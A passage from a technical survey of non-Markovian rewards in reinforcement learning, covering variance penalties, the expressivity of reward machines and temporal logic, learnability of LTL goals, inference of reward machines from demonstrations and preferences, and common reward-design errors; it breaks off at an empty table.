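Variance is harder to handle with added memory. In Bowling and colleagues' example of a variance penalty, the agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. A larger state is enough to capture the best behaviour in this example, but not the designer's preferences as a whole, although Bowling and colleagues think it is enough.

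Suppose the penalty is 4 times the variance. The last column of this table gives the expected value of an ordinary score over histories, G − 4(G − 1)², where G is the total:

| Second choice | Possible totals | Mean − 4 × variance | Expected G − 4(G − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Same as the first reward | 0 or 2 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

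The two goals have the same best policy, and this is no accident. The variance of G is the smallest value that E[(G − b)²] can take for any fixed number b, and the minimum is at b = E[G]. So the penalised mean is

max over b of E[G − 4(G − b)²]

If b is the mean return of the best policy, that policy scores the same under both goals and every other policy scores at most its penalised mean, so the best policy stays best. An agent that records its first reward can learn that policy from the score in the last column. But the designer has to find b first, and b varies between environments.

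However, no score over histories reproduces the full ranking. Suppose the agent can choose a certain total of 0, a certain total of 2 or a coin toss between them. Their penalised means are 0, 2 and −3, so the designer prefers a certain 0 to a coin toss that can't give her less and may give her 2. This violates the independence axiom, and no change to the state can fix that. It is also a good reason to doubt that she wants a variance penalty.

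### Why an expected score cannot reward a mixture

The coin toss illustrates a general limit. Let π and π′ be two policies, and let a third policy, m, follow π with probability p and π′ otherwise, choosing at random before the first step. The probability that m produces any given history is then p times its probability under π plus 1 − p times its probability under π′. For every score f, it follows that

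E_m[f(h)] = p E_π[f(h)] + (1 − p) E_π′[f(h)]

The mixture therefore always scores between the two original policies. This holds even if f uses the entire history, so more memory can't change it.

Suppose a robot has one parcel to give to either of two flatmates, Ann and Ben, and the parcel is worth 10 to whoever gets it. The designer wants to maximise the lower of their expected returns. Giving the parcel to Ann yields 10 for her and 0 for Ben, giving it to Ben yields the reverse, and tossing a coin gives each an expected return of 5. By the designer's rule, the coin toss is better than giving the parcel to either flatmate outright. No expected score can reproduce that ranking, because the coin toss's expected score is the average of the scores for the other two options and so cannot exceed both.

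The robot can satisfy this rule without memory, as long as it can randomise, because for any policy with memory, some memoryless policy has the same discounted visit counts. Skalse and Abate suggest the intuition that the rule causes trouble because the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received, but this isn't the real obstacle.

Their intuition fits a slightly different goal, which is to maximise the expected value of whichever flatmate's total turns out lower. Suppose the robot has two parcels to give.

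| Behaviour | Lower of the two expected totals | Expected lower total |
|---|---|---|
| One parcel each | 10 | 10 |
| A coin toss for each parcel | 10 | 5 |

Under the first goal, these behaviours are equally good, although the coin tosses leave one flatmate with nothing half the time. Under the second goal, one parcel each is better. The second goal is a score over histories, so the robot can pursue it by remembering who got the first parcel. A designer who cares about what each person actually receives can therefore express her goal by keeping a running total for each person.

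Limits on expected quantities have the same problem as the coin toss. Suppose a delivery company has a fast route, which earns 1 and emits one unit more than the legal average, and a slow route, which earns 0 and emits one unit less. The best lawful plan is to use each route half the time, for average earnings of 0.5. The company could charge each trip 0.5 per unit above the limit and credit it 0.5 per unit below. Both routes and the mixture would then be worth 0.5, so the mixture would be optimal, but so would always taking the fast route, which breaks the law. A history-based reward can't do better, because if it makes the mixture optimal, it must make both routes optimal too.

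### What could have happened

Memory also doesn't help much with modal tasks, such as always being able to return to the start, because the history of a robot that stays in the storeroom doesn't show whether the door has locked. The reward could penalise entering any room the robot has never left, but that would keep it out of every new room.

LTL has the same limitation. Skalse and Abate point out that its formulas describe only what does happen, while computation tree logic, a related language, can express many statements about what is possible. For example, a designer can specify that from every state the robot reaches, some path leads back to the start. This lets the designer state the goal, but the robot still has to know or learn where its actions can lead before it can check whether a state satisfies that goal.

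### A comparison of 17 formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms, or ways of specifying a goal. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself, they determined whether the first can express the second.

Scoring histories directly is no more expressive than applying a function to an ordinary discounted return. The proof uses rewards that give every history a different return. For example, if there are nine possible steps, numbered 0 to 8, let each step's reward be its number and let γ be 0.1. A return of 3.07 then means that the agent took step 3, then 0, then 7, and then 0 forever. Because the digits identify the history, the function can give each history any score.

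This shows that a single running total can hold as much information as the full history. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the proof relies on allowing any function, however irregular. A designer who wants a smooth function such as the square root can express much less.

LTL and discounted rewards can each express rankings that the other can't, even if the rewards come from a reward machine. An LTL formula is either true or false of a history, so in a deterministic environment it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order. Discounted rewards can, for example by ranking fast delivery above slow delivery and slow delivery above no delivery.

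LTL has the advantage that a tiny change to a policy can raise the probability of satisfying a formula from 0 to 1. Consider a robot that should eventually go through a door. If it never goes through, it satisfies ◇door with probability 0, but if it goes through with probability 0.001 at each step, it satisfies the formula with probability 1. By contrast, a tiny change to a policy causes only a tiny change in its discounted return. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 for going through, the two policies have returns of 0 and 0.0099.

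The comparison also includes remedies other than memory. One adds a term that depends on the policy's own action probabilities. For example, a bonus for randomness can make an agent play rock, paper and scissors equally often, which no expected score over histories can require. Another remedy uses several rewards. Subramani and colleagues cite Shuwa Miura's work on tasks in which a policy is acceptable if each of several returns reaches a minimum.

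Two rewards of this kind are enough for the "exclusive or" task. The first is 1 whenever Bob takes a₁, the second is 1 whenever he takes a₂, and each return must be at least 4. With γ at 0.9, an action that Bob takes in only one of the two states earns 5.26 or 4.74, depending on the state. Both acceptable policies therefore pass, and the other two fail because each never uses one of the actions. This solution needs no memory, but it lacks the single number that most learning algorithms maximise. More complicated goals can also require many rewards. The most general construction in the comparison uses one for every combination of state, action and next state, or 40,000 for a grid with 100 squares and four actions.

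Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable in general, but they didn't study how hard each one is to optimise. They also considered only stationary policies, but say that many of their results carry over to agents with memory.

### The smallest sufficient memory

Extra memory makes learning slower, so a designer should record no more than necessary. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) works out the smallest memory that a given set of preferences requires in a task of fixed length, where a person's attitudes to time and risk may depend on what has happened so far.

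The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both, and both of these remain true after any further step the two share. Each group of merged histories becomes one memory state. Haskell proves that, under some conditions on the preferences, no smaller memory supports a step-by-step calculation of value.

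In the corridor, histories of a given length that end in the middle cell form two groups, those that have visited the coffee machine and those that haven't, so the agent needs exactly one bit of memory. If the goal is the square root of the total, histories with different totals generally can't be merged, because the same gamble is worth different amounts after each. The risk-averse goal therefore needs far more memory than the errand, though both are easy to describe.

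To apply this test, the designer has to know her preferences over all histories, so she can't use it to decide what to record while she is still unsure what she wants.

### Goals without a deadline

Some LTL goals are hard to learn for a reason that has little to do with memory. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) examines when an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a reasonable number of samples. This "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee must hold in every environment, whatever the transition probabilities are.

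The main theorem is that an LTL formula allows this guarantee if and only if it is finitary, which means that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Coffee within ten steps" is finitary, but the errand ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) is not, because success may come arbitrarily late. The theorem applies even to algorithms that can try any action in any state any number of times, without having to reach that state first.

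For example, suppose a robot must patrol forever without falling (□¬fall) and can choose between two ledges. One is safe, so the robot succeeds with probability 1. On the other, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step, so it will eventually fall, and its probability of success is 0.

Suppose the robot tests each ledge 1,000 times before choosing. The probability that it never falls in these tests is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. If it never falls, it has no evidence about which ledge is safe and can only guess. So if either ledge is equally likely to be the dangerous one, the robot chooses wrongly about 45 percent of the time overall. A million tests would almost certainly reveal this danger, but if the chance of falling were 1 in ten million, they would reveal nothing about 90 percent of the time. Whatever number of tests the designer chooses in advance, the chance of falling could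 be small enough that the tests would usually miss it.

This goal hardly depends on history, since the state needs to record only whether the robot has fallen. An undiscounted Markov reward of −1 for falling causes the same difficulty, because every step of an endless future counts equally.

One reply is to set a deadline. If the robot has to survive only 100 steps, the dangerous ledge fails about 1 percent of the time, so even the wrong choice is nearly optimal. Another is to discount the future within the logic, for example by giving the robot's obligation a small chance of expiring at each step. Michael Littman and colleagues proposed a logic of this kind, called geometric LTL, in 2017. If that chance is 0.01, the dangerous ledge again fails about 1 percent of the time.

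Both replies make the goal learnable by making rare dangers matter less. That is reasonable for a robot that will run for about 100 steps, but not for one that will patrol for years. The designer of a long-running robot can instead look for outside information about the danger. If she knows that any real hazard occurs with probability at least 0.01 per step, 500 tests of a ledge will miss it less than 1 percent of the time.

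Giving the robot the automaton for its formula doesn't solve this problem. In the ledge example, the automaton has only two states, "fallen" and "not fallen". The robot may know the automaton perfectly, but it doesn't know how the world behaves.

### Learning with an observed automaton

Guarantees are also possible for history-based rewards if the designer accepts discounting. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, adapt the older R-Max algorithm. R-Max treats every action as leading to the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it often enough to learn its actual results, so the agent explores what it doesn't yet know.

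If a designer ran R-Max directly on pairs of environment state and automaton state, the agent would have to learn the floor plan twice, once without coffee and once with it. The new algorithm, QR-Max, learns the environment's transitions once and uses them for every automaton state, and it learns the automaton's transitions separately.

Let |S|, |A| and |Q| be the numbers of environment states, actions and automaton states. If the agent has to try each action m times in each environment state, and the automaton is deterministic, the numbers of observations it may need are

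- R-Max on the pairs: |S| |Q| |A| m
- QR-Max: |S| |A| m + |S| |Q|

Trapasso and colleagues set m to 39 in their experiments. For a grid with 108 squares, four actions and a five-state automaton, this gives 84,240 observations for R-Max and 17,388 for QR-Max. They prove that, with high probability, QR-Max acts nearly optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. The bound on that number grows without limit as γ approaches 1, as one would expect from the ledge example.

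They tested the algorithm on office grids where actions sometimes go wrong. In the simplest task, the agent collects a letter, goes back to the start for coffee and takes both to the office. The second task has obstacles that cost 100 to touch. The third is a maze with two coffee machines, where delivering coffee from the farther one earns 1,000 and coffee from the nearer one earns 1. The table gives the average number of steps before each method's policy was statistically indistinguishable from an optimal one:

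| Method | 10 by 10 grid | 12 by 9 office | 15 by 15 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-Max with the automaton's rules | 4,150 | 3,125 | 5,630 |
| QR-Max | 14,483 | 24,222 | 20,150 |
| R-Max on the pairs | 49,759 | 272,080 | 82,000 |
| Q-learning with counterfactual updates | 162,040 | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |

In the maze, Q-learning spent a long time fetching the nearly worthless coffee from the nearer machine. Trapasso and colleagues describe their approach as 10 to 100 times more efficient than the alternatives. That is accurate for the version that knows the automaton's rules, which can also use counterfactual updates. Without the rules, QR-Max needed 3 to 11 times fewer steps than R-Max. This is the fairest comparison because the two algorithms differ mainly in whether they share what they learn about the environment.

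These are small grids. A version for continuous states has a guarantee only if the algorithm divides the states finely enough. More importantly, the agent always sees the automaton's current state. QR-Max doesn't need to know how that state changes, but something has to track the state correctly. If the agent can't see it, the problem becomes partially observable and the guarantee no longer applies.

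### Learning what to remember

An agent without an automaton can try to learn what to remember. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a fixed number of memory states and treats the choice of what to remember much like a choice of action. At each step, the agent draws a new memory state Sₜ based on its previous memory state, previous action and current observation Oₜ. It then draws an action Aₜ based only on Sₜ.

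Let θ be the adjustable parameters and J(θ) the expected total reward over an episode of H steps. They prove that

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π_θ(Sₜ, Aₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ) ]

where Rₜ is the total reward from step t to the end. The agent can estimate this gradient from its own episodes and adjust θ accordingly. It needs no model of the environment, and the rewards may depend on the whole history.

In the corridor, two memory states are enough. At first the agent switches between them at random. Sometimes it switches at the coffee machine and then goes to the office, which earns the reward. The update makes both the switch and the later steps more likely, so over many episodes one memory state can come to mean "has coffee".

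The guarantee is weaker than the one for QR-Max. Over K episodes, the average squared size of the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The agent therefore approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, but that policy may not be the best one. An agent that almost always goes straight to the office also has a gradient near zero, because it almost never discovers that coffee matters.

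Kar and colleagues compared their method with two others that learn a memory by predicting future observations. The five simulated tasks included a maze, a machine that needs repairs and a pole-balancing problem in which the agent sees only velocities. Each method trained for a million steps with ten random seeds, and their method had the highest median result on every task.

Those medians use the best of about 100 evaluations during each run, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates a lot, as this one's does. But the method also does better on the average learning curves. The experiments didn't compare it with standard recurrent networks, which earlier research had found to be a strong baseline for such problems. The five tasks require memory mainly because part of the current situation is hidden, as with the wear on the machine. None requires the agent to do things in a particular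 order, so the experiments don't show whether the method would learn an errand like fetching coffee and then going to the office.

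## Whether non-Markov goals can be inferred from demonstrations and preferences

A designer who can't write down a goal can demonstrate it instead, or say which of two attempts she prefers. If the robot considers goals that depend on history, its candidates are more likely to include the right one, but they also include a huge number of wrong ones. With four labels and rewards of 0 or 1, there are only 16 Markov rewards over labels. A reward machine with three states has 3¹² possible transition tables and 2¹² possible reward tables, or about 2.2 billion combinations. Even after removing duplicates, many of these will fit any short list of demonstrations.

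### Rules that appear by chance

Suppose a teacher repeatedly demonstrates placing eight objects on a table, in a new random order each time because no order is required. Each of the 28 pairs of objects has a probability of 2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 2¹⁻ᵏ of appearing in the same order in all k demonstrations. On average, 28 × 2¹⁻ᵏ pairs will therefore seem to follow an ordering rule that doesn't exist, which is 1.75 pairs after five demonstrations.

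Real rules make this worse. Suppose three of the objects must be stacked in a fixed order, and the teacher picks at random among the overall orders that allow this. A fork that isn't part of the stack then comes before the last stacked object three times out of four, so five demonstrations agree on the order of that pair 24 percent of the time instead of 6 percent.

| Demonstrations | Spurious rules if no order is required | Spurious rules if three objects form a stack |
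|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 25 |
| 3 | 7 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 20 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |

Chance agreement therefore stops being a problem after 10 or 20 demonstrations, but a habit can still be mistaken for a requirement. In the table-setting data that Shah and colleagues used in 2018, people put the fork down before the spoon in 67 of 71 demonstrations. At that rate, ten independent demonstrations would all show this order 56 percent of the time, and 30 would do so 18 percent of the time.

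A prior against rules keeps the robot from mistaking some coincidences for rules. Each demonstration that fits a rule doubles the odds that the demonstrator is following it rather than choosing an order at random, so a rule that starts at odds of 1 to 50 needs six such demonstrations before it becomes more likely than not. The prior delays the discovery of real rules by just as much.

Varied demonstrations rule out false ordering rules much faster. If no order is required, any order and its reverse together contradict all 28 possible rules. If the three objects in the stack must be placed in a fixed order, the teacher can place the other five objects first and the stack last, then place the stack first and the other five in reverse. These two demonstrations leave only the three real rules, but to choose them the teacher has to know which orderings are coincidental.

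By asking questions, the robot can take over the job of ruling out false rules. If it suspects two rules, it can break both in one performance and see whether the teacher accepts the result. If the teacher does, the robot can discard both rules. A rejection means that at least one is real, so the robot has to ask again.

### Success that random actions would rarely achieve

Counting pairs treats every rule as equally easy to satisfy by accident. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, instead calculate how easy each formula is to satisfy in the robot's actual environment. Given n demonstrations, their method scores a candidate formula as follows:

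1. Find p, the fraction of the demonstrations that satisfy the formula.
2. Find q, the probability that an agent choosing actions at random would satisfy it.
3. If p is below q, reject the formula, since the teacher should do at least as well as chance.
4. Otherwise, give it the score n[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The score comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probability distribution that assumes the least beyond what is known. The only assumption about the teacher is that she succeeds with probability p. Each successful history is therefore p/q times as likely as under random actions, and each failure is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. The score is the logarithm of the product of these factors over the demonstrations.

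If all five of a teacher's demonstrations satisfy a formula, the formula's likelihood is proportional to (1/q)⁵, where q is the probability that random actions satisfy it. This is 32 when q is 1/2 and 100,000 when q is 1/10. Shah and colleagues' factor of 2ᴺ is the value of 1/q when each of N clauses independently holds by chance with probability 1/2.

Computing q is slow, so the search avoids it where possible. If one formula implies another and both fit the same demonstrations, the stricter one has the lower q and therefore the higher score. The algorithm starts with the strictest formulas and skips any formula that fits no more demonstrations than one that directly implies it.

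Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this on a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles. The robot already had the rules that it should recharge and avoid lava. The teacher gave five demonstrations of an extra rule, that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. The method picked exactly this rule out of 930 candidates in about 95 seconds, after computing q for 172 of them. They also fitted an ordinary Markov reward to the simpler task of recharging without touching lava, on a version of the grid with no water or drying tiles. The reward worked on that grid, but when they removed one recharging tile, it led the robot through lava.

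This is one worked example, and its candidate list contained the correct formula. The list matters a great deal because the method always prefers the stricter of two formulas that fit the same demonstrations. It cannot reject a coincidental pattern that all the demonstrations share. If the list included a formula that allowed only the five demonstrated histories, the method would choose it.

### Finding the memory when rewards are visible

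The problem is easier if the robot receives the rewards and only has to work out what they depend on. Methods for this case often start by merging the shared beginnings of histories. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) arranges the histories in a prefix tree and assigns a machine state to each node. The label sequences b, aa and ab have eight positions in total, counting the start of each, but only five distinct histories, so the algorithm makes five assignments instead of eight.

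The method in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) also works without labels. It looks for reward conflicts, where the same step earns different rewards on different occasions, as the step from S into O does in the corridor. It then solves an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, to assign a memory state to the start and end of every recorded step. The same step from the same memory state must always lead to the same next memory state and the same reward. The method starts with two memory states, adds more if it finds no solution, and favours solutions in which few steps change the memory.

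Two memory states are enough for the corridor, but the trigger could be either the step into C or the step from C back to S. The data fit both, and it makes no difference which is used, because the agent can't return to S from C without taking both steps.

Hyde and Santos combined this with Q-learning and ran ten trials on each of four office tasks, and the agents learned to act optimally on all four. They needed about 4 conflicting episodes to learn the coffee errand and 44 to learn a patrol of four rooms, but the total solving time rose from 0.1 to 12,000 seconds. One task was to collect coffee and mail in either order and then deliver them. Some of the learned machines covered only one order, because the agents were already getting the full reward and had no reason to try the other. Optimal behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the whole task.

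A second experiment shows how much the timing of rewards matters. An agent had to cook, eat and leave, and its reward for eating depended on how long it had cooked. The method needed an average of 6.2 episodes and 4.4 seconds when the agent received rewards along the way, but 22.4 episodes and 1,102.9 seconds when it received only the total at the end. On a harder version with washing-up, the method took 153.8 seconds with rewards along the way but found no stable solution in 100,000 seconds with only the total.

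### Inferring a machine from behaviour alone

A robot learning from an expert usually sees no rewards and has to infer them. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* extends the usual Bayesian method to rewards that depend on history by recording the sequence of labels preceding each of the expert's actions. To evaluate a candidate reward machine, the algorithm runs each label sequence through it, computes Q-values for the resulting pairs of location and machine state, and assumes that the expert chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(αQ). The prior favours simple machines, in which most events leave the state unchanged and earn no reward.

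The algorithm then searches by making random changes, which gradually get smaller, and returns the best machine it found. On a coffee errand with 100 demonstrations, an agent trained on the inferred machine earned 0.68 per episode on average, compared with 0.55 for the deliberately noisy expert. When one coffee machine made weak coffee worth 1 and the other made strong coffee worth 2, the agent earned 2.0 and the expert 1.37.

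The inferred machines were good enough to act on in the same grid, but these results don't show that the algorithm recovered the right ones. The algorithm was also given the labels, the number of machine states and the possible reward values, which helped it considerably. It returns one machine instead of a probability distribution over machines, and the paper's reason is that it is unclear what averaging two machines would mean. One could average the rewards that the machines give to each history, much as PUnS does with formulas, but the robot would then have to track every machine at once.

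### What a perfect record of behaviour reveals

Even unlimited demonstrations would leave some ambiguity, and *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) works out how much. The paper assumes that the learner knows the labels and the exact probability of each action the agent might take, in every state and after every label sequence up to some length. The agent follows a standard maximum-entropy policy, so every possible action has a nonzero probability.

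The algorithm relies mainly on the fact that if the agent acts differently in the same square after two different label sequences, those sequences must have led to different machine states. It collects all such pairs and uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine in which the two sequences in each pair lead to different states. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then supplies the reward values.

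Shehab and colleagues prove that sequences of length |S|u² are always enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of machine states allowed. When the true machine and the learned machine run side by side, there are at most |S|u² combinations of environment state and two machine states. A longer history must therefore repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination. For a patrol on a 16-square grid with four machine states, the bound is 256, but a length of 6 was enough in practice. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of their states.

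The guarantee is only that the learned machine leads to the same behaviour as the true one in that environment, which is called policy equivalence. In a block-stacking task, the robot had to build configuration a and then b without passing through d. After success it earned a reward of 1 at every step, and after passing through d it earned 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions didn't affect its reward, so it acted at random, and the learner couldn't tell the state after success from the state after failure. More than 1,000 four-state machines fitted the behaviour, and so did a machine with only three states.

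In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the learner isn't given the labels either. It must infer both the machine and the labels using only the squares the agent has visited and how the agent acts next. The same bound on length applies. On the patrol task, a length of 9 was enough to recover the machine and which squares belong to the same room, but not the rooms' names.

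Recording every history up to length 9 produced 414 million pairs of histories that the machine had to send to different states, so Shehab and colleagues also let the learner choose what to ask. The learner samples the remaining candidate machines and looks for two histories that about half of the sample send to the same state and the other half send to different states. It then asks how the agent would act after each history. If the actions differ, it eliminates the candidates that send both histories to the same state, which are about half of those remaining.

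In a warehouse task, the learner started with over 150,000 candidate machines. Using samples of 100, it narrowed them down to the correct one in all 15 trials by length 12, whereas random questions had eliminated almost none by length 20. On the patrol task, choosing questions reduced the stored pairs to 292,000 and roughly halved the running time.

Such queries are much more demanding than asking a person for another demonstration, because each answer must give exact action probabilities. The method also assumes that the agent acts only on its reward. If a teacher puts the dishes down first out of habit, a perfect record of her behaviour will include the habit, and the inferred machine will reward it.

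### Comparing whole histories

Judging two attempts is often easier than demonstrating a task. In the usual method, a person watches two short clips, A and B, and picks one. The learner fits a reward using the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is normally the sum of the rewards for the steps in the clip. An undiscounted sum ignores the order of the steps, so the model predicts an even split between two clips that differ only in order, however consistently the person prefers one of them.

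Recent work still uses sums of this kind. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both collect people's reasons along with their choices. A reason such as "it fetched the coffee first" could identify a rule about order immediately, but a per-step reward can represent that rule only if the state records whether the coffee has been fetched.

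Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replace the sum with

R(clip) = Σ wₜ rₜ

where the reward rₜ may depend on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight wₜ may depend on the whole clip. The weights allow for people who judge a clip mainly by a few striking moments. Kim and colleagues trained agents on real people's preferences and compared them with agents trained on a per-step model, on an earlier history-based model and on each benchmark's own reward. The table gives average scores over eight runs:

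| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Per-step model | Earlier history-based model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Simulated walking and hopping | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robot arm | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

The gain in the maze is large, but it isn't good evidence that people had history-dependent goals. The benchmark's own reward, which scores single steps, did even better, so a good per-step reward exists. The earlier history-based model was barely better than the per-step one in the maze and worse on the robot arm, so access to history can't fully explain the gain. The weights or the network's design probably helped the model find a good reward from few comparisons. Kim and colleagues also drop the weights when they train the agent, so the agent maximises a different total from the one they fitted to people's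 choices.

*RLAF* (2025) provides more direct evidence that an agent can learn a history-dependent goal from comparisons. It generates the comparisons from a known automaton instead of asking people. It proves that the agent's policy will be nearly optimal for the true goal if the comparisons are consistent, the agent explores enough and the reward model can express the goal. It doesn't establish whether this result holds when people make the comparisons.

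A 25-step clip can't show whether a person cares about the order of two events 100 steps apart. Whole episodes can, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that they make it harder to tell which steps led to the preference. Each choice between two clips also provides at most one bit of information, so identifying one formula from a list of 930 with certainty would take at least ten choices.

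### When richer features expose disagreement

Comparisons from several people can also be impossible for any reward to fit, even one that depends on the whole history. Suppose three cooks rank three orders for setting a table, A, B and C. The first cook prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To fit these proportions, a reward would need r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) all to equal ln 2. But the three differences always add up to 0, so they can't all equal ln 2.

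A robot that ignores order would never notice this disagreement, because all three tables look the same when finished. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study this effect for language-model responses. They split a reward model's excess loss, meaning its prediction error beyond the unavoidable minimum, into exactly two parts:

- Embedding loss is the error from treating different responses as the same, because the model's features don't distinguish them.
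- Agreement cost is the error that remains because no single score can fit the pooled preferences over the responses that the features do distinguish.

Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing more cycles. For the three cooks, these effects cancel out. A robot that ignores order predicts an even split for every comparison, which gives an embedding loss of 0.057 per comparison. If the robot sees the order, an even split is still the best it can do, so the same 0.057 becomes an agreement cost.

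Dong and colleagues measured both parts on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. If each new set of features includes the old ones, the model can still represent every reward it could before, so adding features can't worsen its best possible total. The minimum at an intermediate number therefore presumably comes from limited data, imperfect fitting or restrictions on the reward.

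The trade-off is therefore a weak argument against history-based rewards when there is only one teacher. If her choices follow one underlying score with random noise, any cycles in them come from the noise, and the main drawback of richer features is that the robot needs more data. With several teachers, more comparisons measure the disagreement more accurately but can't resolve it, so somebody has to decide how to weigh the teachers' opinions.

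### Evidence that cannot change the odds

*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* gives a precise test of whether more data will help distinguish two candidate models of an environment with memory, where an observation may include a reward. If both models give the same probability to every history that the current policy can produce, Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged however much data the agent collects with that policy.

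An agent can visit every memory state in a model without learning whether the model is right. In one example, an agent sees a cue, "left" or "right", and can then wait or run. The first model predicts that running will reveal the same cue again, while the second predicts either cue with equal probability. Both predict the same results from waiting, so an agent that always waits will never learn which model is right, even though it will visit both of the first model's memory states, one for each cue. If it runs once and sees the other cue, it can rule out the first model.

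The paper's algorithm, PEC, searches the pairs of memory states that the two models can reach together. It either proves that the current policy can't distinguish the two models or finds the shortest experiment that can. PEC's results matched an exhaustive check on all 3,700 pairs of models in the paper's tests.

The same reasoning from Bayes' rule applies to candidate goals. A piece of evidence helps only if the candidates predict it with different probabilities:

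| Two possible readings | Evidence that leaves the odds unchanged | Evidence that can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes first is a rule, or it is a fixed habit | More demonstrations from the same teacher in the same setting | Her judgement of a table set with the forks first |
| Coffee must come before mail, or either order will do | Approval of performances with coffee first | Her judgement of a performance with mail first |
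| The order of two distant events matters, or it doesn't | Comparisons of clips too short to contain both | Comparisons of whole episodes |
| A group of squares is the kitchen, or it is the mailroom | Any amount of unlabelled behaviour | Someone naming the room |

The environment determines which histories are possible, so changing it can also help. *CRED* (2026) therefore chooses a new environment along with the pair of paths it shows a person.

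Choosing the evidence carefully matters most when it takes a long history to tell two models apart. The distinguishability paper tested corridors where only a specific sequence of actions could do so. With five attempts at a sequence of two actions, random exploration typically changed the odds between the models by a factor of about 30, and the designed experiment changed them by about 1,000. For a sequence of eight actions, the designed experiment still changed the odds by a factor of about 1,000, while random exploration barely changed them. On four smaller test problems, designed experiments were no better than random ones.

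The robot also has to plan the whole experiment in advance. In all four small problems, the first action was expected to provide no information by itself. In one, an agent that always chose the most informative next action never found the right pair of actions, but an agent that searched over whole sequences did.

PEC only compares two models that someone has already written down, so the experiments it designs will not test a rule that neither model contains. It is still an open problem whether a set of data can identify the right model within a whole class.

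## Whether reward errors come from the language or from what designers leave unsaid

A more expressive language for goals mainly helps designers who know what they want but can't write it down. Most of the evidence suggests that designers more often forget requirements or misjudge how rewards add up, and they can make those mistakes in any language. A more expressive language would therefore probably prevent few failures, and temporal logic also introduces errors of its own.

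### Markov rewards written by people

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many reinforcement learning researchers never have to design a reward, because they test their methods on benchmarks that already have one. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues studied experts who had to design their own. The agent's task was to eat as often as possible in a small grid world, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They then trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the values.

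Booth and colleagues found that people could overfit a reward to the learning algorithm they were using, so that it worked less well with another. The experts also tended to score each situation by how good it seemed in itself, although the agent maximises the total reward. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.7 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty. An agent that stays beside the water earns about 0.7 per step. An agent that walks between water and food, and spends a third of its time in each state, earns an average of 0.57, so the reward favours staying beside the water and starving.

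The 0.3 bonus for coffee was the same kind of mistake. A correct Markov reward exists in both cases, and in the grid world it is simply 1 when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to reward functions for self-driving cars published in leading venues and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check calculates how often a car could crash and still earn more reward than a parked car. Even for the strictest reward function they assessed this way, that rate was far higher than the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers.

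### The size of a penalty

That flaw concerns the size of a penalty, which is hard to choose even when the designer knows which events are bad. Suppose a delivery car can take a fast road, where it earns 1 per trip but crashes once in 1,000 trips, or a slow road, where it earns 0.9 and crashes once in 10,000. A trip that ends in a crash earns −w instead, and staying parked earns 0.

| Penalty w | Course with the highest expected reward |
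|---|---|
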